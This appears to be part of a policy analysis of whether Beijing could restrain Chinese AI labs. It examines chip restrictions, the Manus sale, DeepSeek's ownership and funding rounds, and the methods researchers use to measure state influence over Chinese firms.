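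In their regulatory examples, both the company and the local government wanted to move faster. The cases are good evidence that a company and a city can together move faster than the ministries in Beijing, but no company in them defied an instruction from the central government. The 15 companies also don't include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, whose models now compete with the leading American ones.

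### Where the schools disagree

The schools differ on whether a company can refuse an order. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai think it is least able to. Triolo thinks a lab might resist, but that this would provoke the harsher measures Beijing has so far avoided. Cheng and Lim say companies seldom need to refuse, because they help write the rules. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used his seat on a national advisory body to propose policies for self-driving cars in 2022. None of these analysts describes an AI lab openly refusing a direct order, so there is better evidence for delay and lobbying than for refusal.

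They also disagree about how unified the Chinese state is. Triolo mostly describes a single state with a single strategy. Singer and Sheehan describe rivalry between agencies in the capital, where the Ministry of Science and Technology lost the lead role on AI to the Cyberspace Administration, which the planning commission then challenged. Cheng and Lim consider the division between the central government and the cities more important. If local officials win promotion by growing AI companies, they have a reason to ignore it when one of those companies exceeds a national limit. That would be involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, because the central government would have intended to comply.

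The third disagreement is about what censorship proves. The Cyberspace Administration checks how models answer politically sensitive questions, and Singer and Sheehan count 238 filings with it by generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. This control is close, but it applies to what the public sees. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public, so a lab doesn't have to register a model under them if it trains the model only for internal use. Singer and Sheehan also write that many companies had wide latitude over frontier safety, meaning the severe risks of the most capable models, though they expected companies to become more cautious about departing from the party's preferences. Censored chatbots are weak evidence that Beijing could halt a training run, because it built its censorship powers for another purpose. Its hold over computing power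 would be more useful for stopping one.

### The crackdown and Nvidia's chips

The crackdown of 2020–22 is strong evidence against applying the bargaining view to matters on which the central leadership insists. Besides stopping Ant's share sale and punishing Didi, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and, in July 2021, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. The government had named TAL Education, one of Cheng and Lim's 15 companies, a national champion two years earlier, but the ban wrecked its main business. TAL complied, and its official status gave it no visible bargaining power. Companies got relief in 2022 because growth faltered, as the theory of cycles would predict, rather than because they had resisted.

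The dispute over Nvidia's chips is a closer test, because it concerns something AI labs need. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with American export controls. The next month the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them. But Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand for the chip was weak, so the companies may have lost little by obeying.

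In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, as Babic and Wong (2026) recount in Fortune. Beijing then required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. Reuters reported in January that officials had approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but Graylin wrote in the spring that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested Nvidia had still sold none. Nvidia's August forecast again assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). American licensing conditions may have contributed to the delay.

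Graylin concludes that China is slowing down its own labs. If so, this is the best evidence that Beijing can restrain its AI companies even when this sets them back. It used guidance and case-by-case approvals, much as Triolo's account would suggest, but apparently to build demand for Chinese chips rather than to limit what the labs could train. The companies could also get around the restriction. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Beijing may have been content with that, but training abroad would be a serious gap in any promise to limit training, because officials can stop chip shipments at customs far more easily than they can detect a training run in another country.

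### Travel limits and the sale of Manus

Chinese officials also have power over the people who work in AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they would disclose sensitive information. Singer and Sheehan repeat reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. If the reports are accurate, officials were treating a private lab's staff much as they treat many civil servants. But informal instructions leave little public record, and it is unclear from the reports how widely officials applied such instructions or how many people travelled anyway.

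The case of Manus, which makes software agents that carry out tasks for users, tested how far this hold extends. Its Chinese founders moved the company to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

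This outcome fits party-state capitalism best, since neither private ownership nor a foreign headquarters put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. But as with Didi, the authorities publicly intervened only after the company had acted. Manus had already left China and found an American buyer. Undoing a sale can return the shares and the money, but it can't remove whatever Meta's engineers learned in the meantime.

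### What each school implies about a promise of restraint

Suppose Beijing promised that no Chinese lab would train a model above an agreed level of capability. If Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai are right, the large companies would obey once Xi made the limit a political priority, because their founders could lose their businesses or freedom if they refused. Washington would then worry mainly that Beijing would deliberately break its promise, since a party that puts its own security first would abandon the limit if it came to see the limit as a threat.

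According to Triolo, Beijing could enforce the promise by withholding computing power, registration and state contracts from a lab that broke it. These tools would work well against a company that sells to the Chinese public, but less well against one that trains abroad or keeps its best model for internal use. Officials who feared driving away talented engineers would also have a reason to enforce the promise gently.

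Under the theory of cycles, Beijing would find restraint easiest while its labs were strong, and hardest after an American breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT. An agreement signed when China was confident would therefore need to survive a shock that made its leaders feel they had fallen behind.

Cheng and Lim's findings give the most reason to expect involuntary defection, since Beijing might intend to keep a commitment while a city protected a lab that brought it investment and prestige. The crackdown suggests that the central government can overcome local interests when it cares enough. But the share sale and tutoring classes it targeted were hard to conceal. A lab could hide a training run, and a city government could help.

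## DeepSeek and the dispute over who directs it

DeepSeek is a good test of these rival accounts because outsiders can trace its ownership from its founding to the end of 2026, and its accusers have put many of their claims in writing.

### A lab that a hedge fund paid for

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses algorithms to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng and friends from Zhejiang University set up the fund in the mid-2010s. *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns* (Brazil, 2025) dates the spin-off to April 2023, when High-Flyer announced a "new, independent research body" that would work on AI instead of trading.

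DeepSeek's money also came from High-Flyer. The House Select Committee on China put the initial funding at $420 million in its April 2025 report. A committee footnote cites a Chinese newspaper headline that describes a first investment of 3 billion yuan, roughly the same sum, as the fund's own money. DeepSeek could also use High-Flyer's supercomputer, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that High-Flyer's automated trading had given the lab a strong base in computing and staff.

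The authorities did not favour High-Flyer, Liang's trading business. Jiang, Cao and colleagues write in the South China Morning Post that it faced mounting regulatory pressure in 2022. That January, the fund publicly denied causing a plunge in Chinese shares.

When DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, Liang controlled the company. Exovera (2025) compiled registration data that month showing two shareholders, Liang with 1 per cent and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en with 99 per cent. The House committee traced the partnership to Liang, and the text of its report mentions no state shareholder.

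R1 made DeepSeek famous within a week. The company claimed to have trained R1's base model for about $6 million, its app went to the top of Apple's download chart, and American shares lost about a trillion dollars. Many Americans then wanted to know who was behind the company.

Radio Free Asia (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, answered in January that DeepSeek had strong connections with the party. It offered two main pieces of evidence. In December 2023, the authorities in Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer as a "National High-tech Enterprise", a status that brings lower taxes and access to research subsidies. Premier Li Qiang had also just invited Liang to Beijing to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. Radio Free Asia took the listing as a sign of support from the top of the government, but more than 400,000 Chinese companies have the same status.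 The invitation is more informative because it shows that the premier's office had noticed Liang by the time R1 came out, but it doesn't show that he took instructions from the government.

### OpenAI's two claims

OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), warned in a March 13, 2025 submission to the White House that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. He immediately went on to describe DeepSeek as already "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available".

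Lehane published no evidence for this description. He gave no figure for a subsidy and identified no official, shareholder or instruction. The only outside source he linked in the passage is a security evaluation of the models by the networking company Cisco, and that evaluation has no bearing on who controls the lab.

On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane also asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, presenting both as ways to stay ahead of China. For data centres in friendly countries, he suggested security rules that could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violate users' privacy. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, read the submission as a request that Washington ban a competitor, and called the argument a tiresome trope already used against Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI had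 much to gain and a large staff watching its rivals, so it would have had strong reason to publish any proof of state control that it could share.

The label "state-subsidized" soon appeared without attribution to OpenAI. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, used it as a plain description of DeepSeek. She may have had other grounds for it, but by May 2025 a reader could easily have taken the subsidy for an established fact.

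### The House committee's evidence

The House committee published far more than OpenAI did, but little of it concerns who directs DeepSeek. Its finding on ownership, that Liang "maintains effective control", supports the view that the company is independent. The committee then lists what it calls significant connections to state interests. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidized innovation corridor in Hangzhou whose official plan invokes Xi Jinping Thought. Liang studied under Xiang Zhiyu, an engineer whose research includes military applications. The committee also mentions ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba.

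The committee cites Brazil's article on Xiang's research, but the article gives a milder picture. Brazil writes that most of Xiang's work concerns civilian vehicles, and the 2011 paper by Xiang and Liang that Brazil identifies is about a camera that tracks moving targets. Brazil describes heavy subsidies for the corridor as a whole but no payment to DeepSeek. Brazil also describes Zhejiang Lab as a centre of the local AI scene but identifies no project that DeepSeek carried out for it. These facts show that Liang built his company in a region where the state spends heavily on technology. The same could be said of most technology companies in Hangzhou, including some that regulators later punished.

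The committee's evidence on data is more specific. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company, had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek also stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data in China, where the security laws apply. This is a sound reason for an American agency to avoid the app. The committee conceded that the extent of the transmission to China Mobile "remains unconfirmed", but a few lines later it called the website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

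The House Select Committee on China made the claim more strongly in its press release and newsletter than in the report. In the press release from the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee wrote that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party". Nine days later, its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), described DeepSeek as operating with links to the Chinese military. The nearest support for this in the April report is the code pointing to China Mobile and the research of Liang's former teacher.

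The committee also cited a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed answers to 85 per cent of questions on politically sensitive topics. It acknowledged that Chinese law requires such censorship, but argued that outsiders must assume the model's outputs serve Beijing because they cannot see how much control the state exercises. As in the TikTok case, this assumption may be a sensible way to judge future risk, but it treats missing evidence as a finding about who directs DeepSeek. The committee's other two charges, distillation and the use of restricted chips, concern whether DeepSeek broke American rules, which a private company might do for its own reasons.

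### The claim of military help

In June 2025 a senior State Department official made the most serious accusation, telling Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue (Reuters, in NDTV, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official also said that DeepSeek passed user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

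The official made one checkable claim, that procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify it. The number would also be hard to interpret, because a military institute would mention DeepSeek if it asked another supplier for a system running one of DeepSeek's free models, even though it bought nothing from DeepSeek. The official seems to have expected this objection, and said that DeepSeek's help went "above and beyond open-source access" and included technology services for PLA research institutions. If that is right, DeepSeek was a military supplier. But the official produced no contract and declined to say whether the attempt to evade the chip controls had worked.

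The lack of documents does not disprove the claim. Washington had not put DeepSeek on any trade blacklist at the time, which could mean that the evidence was thin or that the administration had other priorities during a trade war. The word "willingly" describes a contractor rather than a company acting under orders.

In January 2026 Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, returned to the subject in a letter to the commerce secretary. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reports that he cited Nvidia documents showing that its engineers had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. The documents were new evidence about how DeepSeek built its models, and this time the evidence did not come from an unnamed official. On the state's role, the letter alleged that the Chinese military had later used the models, which leaves open who directed the lab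 when it made them.

### What success brought from Beijing

In early 2025, some analysts thought DeepSeek's real trouble with the state was about to begin. Brazil, whose article supplied some of the committee's accusations, ended it by predicting "increasing pressure from home" as well as more scrutiny abroad. Singer and Sheehan similarly expected labs to grow more cautious about departing from the party's preferences. The argument is that Liang had been free largely because few officials cared what a hedge fund's research arm was doing, and that they would all care after R1.

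Much of what followed fits the prediction. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of prominent private entrepreneurs, including Liang. In March The Information reported that officials in Zhejiang were screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders, at about the time that the company's employees reportedly faced limits on travel. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. According to the newspaper, the attempt failed because of persistent technical problems, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and delayed the model.

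If the Financial Times was right, this episode is better evidence of the state's influence than anything the House committee published. Officials wanted DeepSeek to do something against its interests, and it tried. It stopped when the chips failed, apparently without punishment, so the officials' wish influenced DeepSeek but was not an absolute order. By April 2026, DeepSeek and the officials had moved closer together. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that DeepSeek's V4, released that month, runs on Huawei chips. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to get V4 running on them, since American controls had made its supply of Nvidia chips unreliable.

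### The first outside money

Liang had long turned away outside investors. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, Reuters reported in May 2026 that he had changed his mind because he wanted to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ciw.news, puts more weight on keeping employees. Rivals had hired away several of DeepSeek's researchers, and without a formal valuation the company could not price the share options that might have kept them.

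The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest commercial investors, and they had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. The state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly. It reportedly kept its voting rights and could sell at any time.

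The evidence for these terms is uneven. The Information reported them first. Reuters repeated them but could not verify the details, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. In Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the Wall Street Journal's own sources confirmed the partnership, the five-year lock-up and a direct state investment of about $150 million, but the article does not discuss the state fund's votes. DeepSeek has never announced the round, but company records confirmed part of this in July, when both the partnership and the state fund appeared as shareholders. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts the state fund's share at about 0.28 per cent.

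The newsletter concluded from the state fund's special treatment that a foreign company dealing with DeepSeek is really dealing with both Liang and Beijing. Tencent, one of China's most powerful companies, accepted worse terms than this much smaller state investor. But the fund's vote cannot decide any outcome. In a Chinese company of this type, votes are normally proportional to capital, and even the most important decisions need only two-thirds of them. Liang controlled between 84 and 90 per cent of DeepSeek before the round, depending on the estimate, and WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) still put his holding at 81.6 per cent in August. The state fund would need a golden share or some similar right to block him, and none of these reports mentions one.

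A direct shareholder has the right to see the company's accounts and the minutes of its shareholders' meetings, but investors in Liang's partnership may not. A government that wants to know what a lab is doing could find this right more useful than the vote, although ministries can summon Liang to Beijing and so hardly need shares to question him.

The fund had planned to lead the round, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, but it provided only about 2 per cent of the money. The sources do not say whether Liang resisted a larger state share or the fund decided that it did not need one. Neither explanation fits well with the view that DeepSeek simply follows state orders, and the first would be a rare case of a Chinese AI founder negotiating the state into a smaller share. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, treats the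 arrangement as a victory for Liang, who repeatedly told investors that he would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking.

### A second round with far more state money

The June terms are out of date, because DeepSeek began raising money again in July, with a target of 50 billion yuan. Two people told Reuters that by late October it had raised about twice that from existing and new investors (*DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, The Standard). The Information put the final sum at 105.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) relays The Information's finding that state investors supplied about 27 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in June, a rise from about 1 billion yuan to more than 28 billion. The new investors include China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokerage CITIC Securities.

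*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports from company records that 31 investors joined a new partnership, which owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, and that they have no voting rights, just like the commercial investors in June. Liang owns 99 per cent of the firm that manages this partnership (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*), so he controls its votes as well. If state investors hold 27 per cent of the partnership, their indirect interest in DeepSeek is a little under 5 per cent.

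These investors also have different interests. China Mobile sells cloud services and may want DeepSeek as a partner, while China Life is looking for returns. But the party appoints the heads of the large state-owned groups, who very likely considered whether Beijing would approve before putting billions of yuan into the country's best-known AI lab.

The connection between DeepSeek and China Mobile that the House committee cited in April 2025 was some code in a login page. By November 2026, China Mobile's investment arm was one of the largest investors in the second partnership, with a 7.7 per cent stake. The committee can fairly say that the two companies have become closer, but the investment is not evidence of what their relationship was 19 months earlier.

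DeepSeek's plan to sell shares to the public probably gives officials more leverage than any of these stakes. The company has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, where the exchange must approve the application and the national securities regulator must then register it. Regulators stopped Ant's planned listing on the same market in 2020. Liang, whose fortune one Chinese rich list puts at 280 billion yuan, and his investors now have a great deal to lose by displeasing officials.

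### Early 2025 and late 2026

In early 2025, nothing that DeepSeek's accusers had published supported the label "state-controlled". The best public evidence showed a private lab controlled by its founder and funded by his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Like every Chinese lab, it obeyed the censorship rules and could not have refused the security services. The evidence for "state-subsidized" was weak at best, consisting of a tax status that High-Flyer shared with hundreds of thousands of companies. The claim of military help could have been true, but its only public source was an anonymous official.

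By late 2026, state investors had put almost 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, one state fund held shares directly, officials had influenced the company's choice of chips, and any stock market listing depended on regulators. The state investors expect a profit, and if they paid the same price as Tencent, "state-subsidized" is not quite the right term for their investment. Liang also still held voting control. The evidence fits Triolo's idea of state steering much better than it fits state command.

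Liang's control matters for any promise of restraint because no one else would have to agree to it. If Beijing persuaded or frightened him into stopping a training run, no outside shareholder could insist that it continue. If he refused, none could overrule him, and officials would have to use the regulators, the chip supply or the police. He has also promised investors to keep releasing open models, so an order to keep a finished model secret would be a much more direct test of Beijing's power to restrain DeepSeek than the ownership records are. There is no public sign that anyone has given such an order.

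### Whether suspicion helped to make a champion

One possible explanation for the change is that the accusations were partly self-fulfilling. American chip controls gave DeepSeek a reason to work with Huawei, which brought it into line with Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency. Bans on its app made it harder to earn money abroad, so Chinese customers and investors became more important. In October 2026, the US government banned federal agencies from using DeepSeek, and China said it would protect its firms. Two days later, Reuters reported that the second round was nearly complete. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai describe this kind of spiral for Chinese business as a whole.

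The idea that American suspicion pushed DeepSeek closer to the Chinese state remains a hypothesis. None of the reports on the funding rounds names that suspicion as a reason for taking state money, and the other explanations are strong. R1 would have drawn Beijing's attention whatever Washington said about it, and the premier's invitation came before any of the American accusations described here. Training large models had also become too expensive for a hedge fund. The Information attributed the doubling of the second round to the rising price of advanced Nvidia chips and to fear that the AI boom might collapse. In China, anyone raising more than 100 billion yuan is likely to end up talking to state investors.

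Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese labs would help test this hypothesis. If labs that needed as much money but attracted little American suspicion took state capital on similar terms, then suspicion explains little about DeepSeek. If they stayed with private investors, the hypothesis would be more plausible. Chips are the most promising place to look for an effect, because American policy affects DeepSeek's choices there fairly directly. But export controls would have had much the same effect even if every official in Washington had believed that DeepSeek was independent.

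## How researchers measure state influence over Chinese firms

To compare DeepSeek with other labs, analysts need measures of state influence that work for more than one company. Economists and lawyers have developed several, mostly to study economic growth or settle trade disputes. These measures rely on things researchers can count or look up, such as shares, board seats, party branches and contracts. They capture a government's power to make a company stop what it is doing indirectly at best, because that power leaves almost no record until the government uses it.

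### Tracing shares through company registers

Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, so a researcher can trace a government body's holdings from one company to the next and multiply the percentages to find its stake in the last one. If several chains lead to the same company, the researcher adds the results. DeepSeek's first funding round is an example, though the investor was private. According to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026), the luggage maker Anhui Korrun put 40 million yuan into a fund of 2.9 billion yuan, for a share of about 1.38 per cent. The fund acquired 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek. Korrun's indirect stake in DeepSeek was therefore 1.38 per cent of 0.8265 per cent, or 0.0114 per cent.

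Allen, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Centralization or Decentralization?*, mapped the ownership chains of 40 million registered firms from 1990 to 2017. They measured the state's stake in each firm and the number of steps between the firm and the central, provincial or city government. Over the period, the central government's share of ownership fell, while local governments came to own more through longer chains.

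Meyer's *State Management and Malign Growth* cites this research's finding that about 968,000 firms had direct or indirect state ownership of at least 10 per cent in 2017. They made up just over 1 per cent of all firms but held 48 per cent of registered capital, the sum that shareholders formally commit to a company. Local governments held shares in about 601,000 of them, provincial governments in 167,000 and the central government in 200,000.

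Other accounts of the same research give different figures. Meyer counts nearly 90 million firms in total, whereas Allen and colleagues count 40 million, of which 968,000 would be 2.4 per cent. *Reassessing the Role of State Ownership in China's Economy*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, counts 867,000 firms with any state ownership. That is lower than the number with at least 10 per cent state ownership, when it should be higher, so the two counts probably come from different versions of the data.

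The figures for capital vary even more. The Stanford brief attributes about 68 per cent of all capital to firms with some state ownership. Another version of the paper, also called *Centralization or decentralization?*, gives 85 per cent for firms that the state wholly or partly owns, but only 31 per cent for the state's own capital. Much of the gap between the last two figures arises because the higher one includes all the capital of partly state-owned firms, while the lower one includes only the state's part of it. Any single percentage for the state's share of Chinese business therefore depends on the definition used.

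The 10 per cent cut-off can misclassify firms in both directions. If a government owns 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, and so on, its stake in the fourth company is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 6.8 per cent. The method would miss this company, although the government can outvote all other shareholders at each step. But if a state investor holds 12 per cent of a firm and the founder holds 80 per cent, the method counts the firm even though the founder can always outvote the state investor.

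Meyer accepts that registration data cannot show whether the state controls these firms. As a rough guide, he uses a World Bank database of firms in 91 other developing countries. Its compilers judged that the state effectively controlled 76,000 of the 87,000 firms in which it held at least 10 per cent. About a quarter of the 76,000 were majority state-owned, where control is expected. If the compilers counted every majority-owned firm as controlled, they also found control in roughly 57,000 of 68,000 minority-owned firms, or 84 per cent. However, they judged control from firms' corporate and shareholding structures, not from whether they obeyed the state, and the database does not include China.

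Meyer's example shows why researchers need separate evidence that a firm obeys the state. China International Marine Containers, the world's largest maker of shipping containers, consolidated its industry in defiance of its biggest state shareholder, the shipping group COSCO, which wanted to keep it as a captive supplier. COSCO eventually sold its shares. The US Justice Department nevertheless treated the company as part of a state bloc when opposing its purchase of a Danish rival. The department argued that the deal would have put over 90 per cent of the world's production of insulated and refrigerated containers under Chinese state-owned or state-controlled firms.

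### Why ownership is a poor guide to control

In *Beyond Ownership* (2014; published in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2015), Milhaupt and Zheng criticize the "ownership bias" of treating Chinese state capitalism as a matter of state-owned enterprises. They argue that large private firms resemble state-owned ones in much of what ownership is supposed to explain, including closeness to officials, the pursuit of government policy, subsidies and access to markets. Large firms of both kinds grow by cultivating the officials who hand out these advantages. Milhaupt and Zheng conclude that the state therefore has less control over the companies it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

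Cheng and Lim's evidence includes a count of political ties. They report that only five of China's top 100 private companies had a founder or controller without formal ties to the party-state. They find the same pattern in AI, where the heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies.

The argument against relying on ownership is convincing, and it fits both Ant's obedience and the container maker's defiance. But counting political ties is a poor replacement. If 95 of the top 100 companies have such ties, an analyst cannot use them to tell which of the 95 would obey an unwelcome order. A seat in a national body can also be a reward, protection or a chance to lobby, as it was for Baidu's Robin Li.

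### Golden shares, board seats and party branches

Some researchers look at the rights attached to shares instead of the number of shares. The main example is golden shares, many of which are only 1 per cent of a company. Cheng and Lim trace the idea to a 2013 party proposal for "special management shares" in state-owned media companies. Officials later extended it to private internet companies, and a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration took small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

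Researchers can easily miss such stakes if they look at the wrong company in a group. Cheng and Lim's table of 15 AI "national champions" generally covers the listed parent companies, so it gives Tencent's state ownership as zero even though their text describes a state stake in a Tencent subsidiary. Their average of 6.17 per cent is also misleading, because ten of the 15 companies have no state equity in the table and the surveillance company Hikvision accounts for almost half of the total.

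Board seats are harder to interpret. When the state-owned operator China Mobile bought into the speech-recognition company iFlytek, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one member nominated by China Mobile. China Mobile promised in turn not to raise its stake without the controlling shareholders' consent. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman and party secretary of a city-owned investment company sits on the strategy committee. Ping An disclosed in its 2024 results that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions, which Cheng and Lim take as a sign that the members have real influence. The disclosure could also be standard wording, and they don't identify any suggestion that Ping An would otherwise have rejected. They first describe iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders but later call the state a non-controlling shareholder in both.

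Counts of party organizations are less precise than they look. The party reported that 1.877 million private companies, or 73.1 per cent, had party organizations at the end of 2017. But China had about 27 million registered private companies at the time, and 1.877 million is about 7 per cent of that. The published percentage must therefore refer to a much smaller group, presumably companies above a certain size or with enough party members. The count also doesn't distinguish a branch that meets to study speeches from one that vets senior appointments.

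### Counting investments and contracts

Researchers often count deals involving state-linked investors because commercial databases already record them. PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, counted fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025 (cited in Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*).

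The rising count of AI deals with state investors is strong evidence that the state has become a much more common investor, but not that it has gained control over the companies. A city fund that buys 1 per cent and makes no demands adds as much to the count as a ministry's fund that leads the round. Readers also need the total number of AI deals, which changed over the period, to work out the state's share. The value of Chinese AI deals fell from a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021 to between $10 billion and $11 billion a year from 2024, so state investors may have become more prominent partly because private investors left.

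Early reports can also misclassify a deal. Lazarus wrote in May 2026 that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, with the state's main semiconductor fund as lead investor. When the round closed in June, the state had invested through a different fund, which was not the lead investor.

Researchers use procurement data to study the state as a customer. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected the contracts under which Chinese public security agencies bought facial-recognition technology. They estimated how much data a contractor could access based on the agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. They then compared the amount of software that companies released before and after winning contracts with data-rich and data-poor agencies. Companies that won contracts with data-rich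 agencies later developed substantially more commercial software than those that won contracts with data-poor ones.

In *AI-tocracy*, also from 2023, the same economists and Andrew Kao added data on protests. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The contractors also innovated more for both government and commercial customers.

Both papers provide good evidence that government demand influenced what these companies built. The companies wanted the business, so the contracts are not evidence of obedience. Cheng and Lim doubt that contractors could keep the data, citing contracts like Yitu's that required deletion. This is an objection to one explanation for the measured increase in software, but it does not account for the increase.

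Procurement data are less useful for studying developers of large language models. Military buyers keep some purchases secret, and an agency that downloads a free model may not need a contract.

### Asking whether companies want the state as an investor

In *Investing with the Government* (Journal of Political Economy, 2024), the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu used an experiment to study how Chinese investment firms regard state investors. They worked with a leading provider of services to China's venture capital and private equity industry. They asked fund managers to rate invented investor profiles and randomly varied the characteristics in them, including government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match them with real investors.

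The average private manager disliked investors with government ties, but government-owned managers did not. The dislike was strongest among the best-performing firms. In additional surveys, the main reason was political interference in decisions.

State investors usually differ from private ones in size, patience and location, so a simple comparison of real deals would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of government ties. The experiment separates them by varying investors' characteristics at random. But it measures the interference that managers expect, which may be more or less than they would experience, and the participants managed investment funds, not AI labs.

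The result also suggests a problem with ownership data. If the strongest firms avoid state money, it will tend to go to firms with fewer other sources of funding. According to the Stanford brief, firms with closer equity ties to the government grow faster but are less profitable and less efficient than those with more distant ties. Some of that difference may exist before the state invests.

DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨小小, 2026) reports that in its second funding round the company screened potential investors and left them almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through a holding structure like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek was evidently not desperate for state money. But investors negotiate over profit and access, so a lab that can refuse a state fund may still obey a regulator.

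### When is a company a "public body"?

Trade law has the most developed test of when a company's conduct counts as the state's. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, a government can impose extra duties on imports that benefited from a foreign subsidy. The subsidy must come from a government or "any public body", or from a private body that the government "entrusts or directs" to provide it. For example, when a Chinese state-owned steelmaker sells cheap steel to a pipe manufacturer, the sale can count as a subsidy only if the steelmaker is a public body or acted on the government's instructions.

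The US Commerce Department treated several Chinese state-owned suppliers as public bodies mainly because the government owned most of their shares. China challenged this, and in 2010 a WTO panel accepted the American view that government control was enough. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding in March 2011, holding that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". Majority ownership was not enough, although "meaningful control" by the government could count as evidence of such authority.

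The Appellate Body rejected the department's finding on the industrial suppliers but upheld its finding on China's state-owned commercial banks. For the banks, the department had evidence beyond ownership, including a law that required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy.

American officials have argued ever since that this test is too strict. They say a government that appoints a company's managers can get cheap steel from them without delegating formal authority, and the evidence of how it did so is likely to be in its own files. In January 2020, the European Union and Japan joined the United States in criticizing the ruling. Supporters of the test argue that one based on ownership would treat every sale by a state-owned company as an act of government, even those made purely for profit. The Appellate Body can no longer settle the matter because it has lacked enough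 members to hear appeals since December 2019.

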